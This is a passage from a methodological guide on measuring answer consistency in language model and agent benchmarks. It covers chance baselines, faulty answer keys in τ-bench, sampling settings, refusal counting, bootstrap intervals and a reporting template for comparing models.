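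The accuracy scores also seem unreliable for individual answers. When Raj and colleagues kept only the text-davinci-003 answers scored as accurate, agreement among them was 60.4%. If each question had one right answer and the scoring were sound, agreement would have been close to 100%. Some questions have several acceptable answers, and the programs that judged accuracy and agreement probably also made mistakes.

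Accuracy and consistency can also move in opposite directions within the same models. Lunardi and colleagues had models reason step by step five times and took the majority answer. Accuracy typically rose by less than 3%, while consistency across paraphrases fell by about 7%. The mixed results on model size from Rabanser and colleagues and from Hägele and colleagues can't settle the disagreement, because the studies used different measures.

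### Steps for checking a scaling claim

Researchers can check most claims about consistency and scale with data they already have.

1. Plot consistency against accuracy as well as against size. If models of different sizes fall on the same curve when plotted against accuracy, size adds nothing that accuracy doesn't already predict. Mark any model that always gives the same answer or rarely gives a valid one, and show the trend with and without it.

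2. Add the curve for unrelated answers to the accuracy plot. For questions with k options and equally hard wordings, this is p² + (1 − p)²/(k − 1). With four options, it passes through 33% at 50% accuracy, 58% at 75% and 81% at 90%. The small invented model is 27 points above the curve, and the large one is 6 points above it. This gap has less room to grow as accuracy rises, so a shrinking gap doesn't by itself show that consistency has fallen.

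3. Recompute the trend with two further measures that disagree about what "no change" means. Error consistency and the odds ratio are a good pair for right-or-wrong results, because a constant value of one implies a changing value of the other as accuracy rises. Error consistency and CAPA are a weaker pair, because they share most of their assumptions.

4. Report every reversal next to the main result. For the invented models, a summary that gives the rise in answer agreement should also give the fall in error consistency and the nearly level odds ratio.

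## Avoid the common errors in comparing models

Every consistency measure starts from counts of matching and non-matching answers, and errors in those counts can easily be larger than the difference between two models. These errors can come from the test data, the sampling or the way answers are matched. Even when the counts are correct, the statistics calculated from them can be misleading.

### Wrong answer keys

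If a task's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly every time is marked wrong every time. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) audited the customer-service test τ-bench, and Rabanser and colleagues exclude 24 of its 50 airline tasks because of that audit. In one faulty task, the airline's policy allows a certificate for a delayed flight only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation. The customer wants neither, but the key requires a $150 certificate, so an agent that follows the policy always fails.

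The grading program can have the same fault. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task in the successor test, τ²-bench, in which a user cancels two reservations and asks what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answers $708, but the grader looks for "1628", a total that includes the cancelled reservations.

Leaving out the faulty airline tasks raised accuracy but not consistency. The table averages the scores of 13 agents from Princeton University's pages for the full test and the clean subset. Both pages use the older outcome score, the share of tasks on which all runs agree.

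| | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44% | 62% |
| Tasks on which all runs agree | 52% | 52% |

The second row doesn't change, but the outcomes the runs agreed on probably did. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) audited the tasks themselves and found faults in 25 of the 50. Without those tasks, the average share that an agent solved in all five runs rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 agents. If these agents behaved like Princeton's, the share they failed every time fell from about 31% to about 12%.

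Wrong answer keys can also make an erratic agent look consistent. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0. If wrong keys make it fail half the tasks every time, its ICC rises to 0.67. Answer agreement avoids this problem because it doesn't use the key.

To find faulty tasks, Kirgis and colleagues looked for those that agents solved in under 5% of attempts and that more capable agents failed relatively more often. They then asked language models whether each result should pass, without showing them the official grade, and checked every task by hand. This search is good at finding answer keys that reject right answers, but it can miss keys that accept wrong ones, so evaluators should also check a random sample of tasks that agents passed. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) describes a similar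 mix of automated and human checks for database questions, in which an agent tests each reference answer by running queries and experts review its report.

Correcting a task's answer key is better than deleting the task, because deletion changes what the test covers. Evaluators should also name the version of the benchmark they used. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the maintainers released corrected tasks in March 2026 as τ³-bench and marked the original as outdated.

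### Variants that change the task

When many models change their answer on the same variant, the variant may have changed the question. Such variants inflate strong models' disagreement counts by a larger proportion, partly because strong models are more likely to change their answers in response. Even if both models in the running example changed their answers on 30 such variants, those pairs would make up 23% of the large model's 130 disagreements but only 7.5% of the small model's 400.

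A change to the instructions can have a similar effect. *SCORE* tested nine open models with ten prompts that were meant to be equivalent. One told the model both to reply with a single letter and to conclude with a sentence containing that letter. With this prompt, every model's accuracy dropped sharply on the two multiple-choice tests. The instructions contradict each other, and the first leaves no room for reasoning, so the prompt sets a different task. *SCORE* excluded it from further analysis, which raised Mistral Large's lowest accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 49.9% to 59.2%.

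Evaluators should remove a faulty variant for every model, ideally before they see the consistency scores. Otherwise they may remove only the variants that hurt a favored model.

Consistency scores from tests with different numbers of options aren't directly comparable either. In *SCORE*, every model was more consistent on AGIEval, a set of exam questions with up to five options, than on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. Across the ten prompts, Llama-3.1 8B's answers agreed 59.7% of the time on AGIEval and 47.9% on MMLU-Pro. The model was also more accurate on AGIEval (53.9% compared with 44.4%). With those accuracies and numbers of options, unrelated answers would agree about 34% of the time on AGIEval and 23% on MMLU-Pro, so the differences in accuracy and number of options explain nearly all of the 12-point gap in consistency.

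### Temperature and the number of runs

Giving two models the same temperature doesn't make their answers equally random. *SCORE* sampled five answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7, and separately varied the prompt and the order of the options. The table shows two models with almost the same accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

| | Accuracy | Agreement, repeated samples | Agreement, option orders | Agreement, prompts |
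|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 44.6% | 92.5% | 65.9% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 45.1% | 54.4% | 59.6% | 47.9% |

Qwen2 leads in consistency by 38 points over repeated samples but by only one point across prompts. This may be because it reasons less before answering, which leaves fewer places for a random choice to change the result. Consistency over repeated samples is a poor guide to how these two models handle rewording.

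Researchers sometimes compare models run at different sampling settings without stating this prominently. In the study by Rabanser and colleagues, reasoning models had no temperature setting and ran at their developers' defaults instead of at zero. Any comparison between reasoning models and others in that study is therefore partly a comparison of settings.

At a temperature above zero, some of the disagreement between a model's answers to two wordings of a question is random. The evaluator can estimate how much by asking each wording at least twice.

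If a score requires all runs to agree, the models being compared also need the same number of runs, because that score tends to fall as runs are added. Llama-3.1 8B's answers agreed in 54.4% of pairs of runs, but all five runs gave the same answer on only 37.9% of questions. The average over pairs doesn't systematically fall as runs are added, although some other scores are biased when there are few runs.

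### Refusals and unreadable answers

A model that refuses a question twice has arguably been consistent, but it hasn't given the same answer twice. How researchers count these cases can reverse a comparison. If 60 of the small model's 200 repeated wrong answers were really double refusals, excluding them would leave 140.

| Double refusals count as | Small model's answer agreement | Small model's same-mistake rate |
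|---|---|---|
| The same answer | 60% | 50% |
| Different answers | 54% | 35% |
| Missing data | 57% | 41% |

The large model's same-mistake rate is 40%, so the small model repeats its mistakes more often under two of the rules and less often under the other.

Unreadable answers cause a similar problem. *SCORE* stopped each response after 1,024 tokens and read a multiple-choice answer only from a set closing phrase. It didn't try to recover answers in other formats, so that the same rule applied to every model. This is fair to models that follow instructions, but a model that always reaches the right answer and sometimes omits the phrase will look inconsistent.

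Evaluators should record refusals, answers that hit the length limit and unreadable answers as separate categories, and report how common each is for every model. If any of them is common, they should compute the consistency score under more than one rule for counting these answers.

### A preference for one option position

Some models favor a certain position in the list of options, especially on questions they can't answer reliably. Whether this raises or lowers their consistency depends on the variants. Suppose a model answers half the questions on a four-option test correctly in every variant and picks the first option on the rest. If the variants only reword the questions, its answers agree 100% of the time. If they rotate the options so that each one comes first once, the model picks a different option each time on the other half, and its agreement falls to 50%.

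*SCORE* looked for preferences for certain answer positions by putting every correct answer in the first position, then every correct answer in the second, and so on. On AGIEval, Mistral Nemo 12B's accuracy ranged from 35.9% to 65.1% depending on the position, while Llama-3.1 405B's ranged only from 75.3% to 77.3%.

The fix is to rotate the options through every position and compare the content of the chosen options, not their letters. Comparing letters would give a model that always picks A a consistency score of 100%.

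### Matching free-form answers

Comparing free-form answers requires a rule for when two answers are the same. Strict string matching counts "Rabat" and "The capital is Rabat" as different, so it penalizes models that vary their phrasing. Measures based on shared words treat "Rabat is the capital" and "Rabat is not the capital" as the same because they have nearly all their words in common, even though they contradict each other.

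Wu and colleagues tested how well automatic measures match human judgment. They took 50 questions about short texts from the CoQA dataset and 50 prompts that real users had sent to chatbots, and had one of three small open models answer each prompt ten times. Then 2,976 people each rated five pairs of answers for similarity in meaning, on a six-point scale.

Overall, four common measures had rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.75 with the human ratings. Two, BLEU and ROUGE, count shared words and phrases, and the other two, BERTScore and USE, compare numerical representations of the text. The correlations for individual models were only 0.51 to 0.70 on the real user prompts but went as high as 0.91 on CoQA.

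Part of the higher correlation on CoQA may come from identical answers, which any measure can score correctly. Mistral had the most distinct pairs of answers and the lowest correlations on CoQA of the three models, at 0.53 to 0.66. Agreement between the human raters was only 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even after Wu and colleagues removed the highest and lowest rating for each pair, so noise in the ratings probably lowered the correlations somewhat.

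For questions with short answers, evaluators can avoid much of the problem by extracting the final answer and comparing only that. *SCORE* does this for mathematics, where a program checks whether two expressions are equivalent. For longer answers, a person should label a sample of pairs from every model. If the matching rule misses a share m of true matches and wrongly accepts a share f of true mismatches, then

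true agreement = (observed agreement − f) / (1 − m − f).

Suppose m is 10% and f is 5% for both invented models. The large model's agreement would appear to be 79% instead of 87%, and the small model's 56% instead of 60%. The errors would shrink the measured gap from 27 points to 23. This gap could be even more misleading if the rule worked better for one model's style than the other's.

If each question has only one right answer, you can quickly check the grader and the matching rule without extra labels. Responses to the same question that are marked correct should match each other, and if they don't, the grader or the matching rule has made a mistake.

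### Too few errors to compare

Accurate models leave few errors to study. The same-mistake rates in the running example are 50% (200 of 400) for the small model and 40% (20 of 50) for the large one, with standard errors of √(0.5 × 0.5/400) = 2.5 points and √(0.4 × 0.6/50) = 6.9 points. The 10-point difference therefore has a standard error of √(2.5² + 6.9²) = 7.4 points.

That makes the difference only 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. If the rates stayed the same, the test would need about twice as many questions for the difference to reach the usual 5% significance level. It would need about four times as many to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

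Error consistency is uncertain for the same reason. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of classifiers with a true error consistency of 0.5 and found that the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. They recommend at least 1,000 trials and an accuracy of around 75%, and advise against accuracies above 90%. Evaluators can rarely set a language model's accuracy directly, but they can lower it by using a harder test.

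The estimate is also too low on average when there are few trials and accuracy is very high, because error consistency is zero if exactly one of the two sets of answers is perfect. This happens often on short tests, because a model with 98% accuracy has a 55% chance of a perfect score on 30 questions.

Klein and colleagues also reanalyzed a well-known comparison of 52 image classifiers with people. The main result, that people are more consistent with one another than with the classifiers, held up. The ranking of the classifiers was less certain, because every classifier's interval overlapped its neighbors'. In Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten could have ranked second on this measure.

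### Resample whole questions

Klein and colleagues calculate their intervals with the bootstrap, which estimates how much a score would vary if the test had used different questions. For the running example, the evaluator draws 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Each question brings both of its responses with it. The evaluator recomputes the score, repeats the process thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. (Geirhos and colleagues also used sampling, because Cohen's original formula for kappa's interval turned out to be wrong.)

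Resampling individual responses instead of whole questions is a serious mistake. With two wordings, it breaks up the pairs and destroys the agreement that the score is meant to measure. With repeated runs, it treats five attempts at one task as attempts at five tasks. That assumption understates the variance of average accuracy over K runs per task by a factor of 1 + (K − 1) × ICC. With an ICC of 0.75 and five runs, the factor is 4, so the interval should be twice as wide.

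Sometimes even whole questions are too small a unit to resample. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a test of 201 agent tasks built from 47 templates, with four or five tasks per template. Tasks from one template share a trap, so an agent that falls for it once will probably do so again. The paper therefore resamples templates rather than individual tasks.

To compare two models, the evaluator should draw the same questions for both each time and compute the difference between their scores. Checking whether the models' separate intervals overlap is less sensitive because it ignores that both models faced the same hard questions.

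An interval doesn't include uncertainty about which measure to use. In the running example, the difference in error consistency is statistically significant, but the odds ratios of 16 (12 to 22) and 17 (10 to 28) don't indicate a difference. Testing the models on more questions would narrow the intervals but wouldn't settle which measure to use.

### Correlations built into the data

Studies often plot accuracy against consistency for many models and report the correlation. If both scores come from the same responses, luck alone can produce a correlation. A lucky right answer raises a model's accuracy, and it also raises the model's consistency if the model answers the other wording of the question correctly.

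Chance alone can produce a very strong correlation between accuracy and answer agreement. For example, identical models might each have a 90% chance of answering any four-option question correctly in each wording, with independent answers and mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong options. Their scores would differ only by luck, but the expected correlation would be about 0.94. If the chance of a correct answer were 50%, the expected correlation would be 0.5.

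The evaluator can solve this part of the problem by measuring accuracy on one half of the questions and consistency on the other, then correlating the two across models. The evaluator then swaps the halves, repeats the calculation, and averages the two correlations. For the identical models, the expected correlation drops to zero. The result depends on the split, so it is best to average over many random splits. Questions from one template should stay in the same half.

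Split halves matter most when tests are short or models have similar accuracy. On 1,000 questions, chance variation in a 90% model's accuracy, averaged over two unrelated wordings, has a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. This is negligible if the models' true accuracies range from 50% to 90%. Nearly all of the correlation then comes from real differences in accuracy, and removing it requires a measure that adjusts for accuracy.

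### A reporting template

The table below reports the running example so that readers can check the comparison and compute other measures. It assumes one run per wording at a temperature of zero, with no refusals or unreadable answers. The 95% intervals, in parentheses, are calculated with standard formulas that treat the two models' results as independent, because the invented example has no item-level data to resample.

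| | Small model | Large model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first wording | 50% (47 to 53) | 90% (88 to 92) | +40 (36 to 44) |
| Accuracy, second wording | 50% (47 to 53) | 90% (88 to 92) | +40 (36 to 44) |
| Right on both | 400 | 850 | |
| Right on the first only | 100 | 50 | |
| Right on the second only | 100 | 50 | |
| Wrong on both, same answer | 200 | 20 | |
| Wrong on both, different answers | 200 | 30 | |
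| Same-mistake rate | 50% (45 to 55) | 40% (26 to 54) | −10 (−24 to +4) |
| Answer agreement | 60% (57 to 63) | 87% (85 to 89) | +27 (23 to 31) |
| Chance agreement on correctness, accuracy-matched | 50% | 82% | |
| Error consistency with that baseline | 0.60 (0.55 to 0.65) | 0.44 (0.35 to 0.54) | −0.16 (−0.26 to −0.05) |

With more than two variants, the evaluator can report the five counts for each pair of variants, or average them over pairs if there are many. The evaluator should also publish a file with one row per response, including the question, variant, run, model version, sampling settings, full text, extracted answer and grade. Anyone can then correct a faulty answer key, change the rule for refusals or resample the questions without running the models again.

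*SCORE* is a good example of current practice and reports more than most evaluations, which often give one accuracy from one prompt. For each model and test, it reports average accuracy, the lowest and highest accuracy across variants, and the share of answer pairs that match. It doesn't report confidence intervals, adjust consistency for accuracy, or separate repeated right answers from repeated wrong ones.

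The range from lowest to highest accuracy can't replace an interval, because the range tends to widen as an evaluator adds variants and some of it is noise. Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy on AGIEval ranged from 53.6% to 56.6% over five random seeds with nothing else changed.

The missing adjustment matters for one of *SCORE*'s conclusions. When the order of the options changed on MMLU-Pro, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B each gave matching answers about 76% of the time, although the newer model was almost ten points more accurate (67.0% against 57.5%). *SCORE* cites this as evidence that higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean greater consistency. That is true of the raw score, but correct answers can account for less of the older model's agreement. It must have repeated wrong answers on at least about 19% of pairs, compared with at least 10% for the newer model. With an accuracy-matched baseline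 for ten options, kappa is about 0.63 for the older model and 0.57 for the newer one. Reporting the counts in the template would give exact figures instead of these minimums.

Item-level data would also help readers correct simple errors. For the ten prompts, *SCORE* reports that Qwen2 72B has an average accuracy of 67.6% on MATH but a range of 52.1% to 65.2%, which doesn't include the average. The range and the consistency score beside it are almost identical to the model's results on MMLU-Pro, so they were probably copied from there by mistake.
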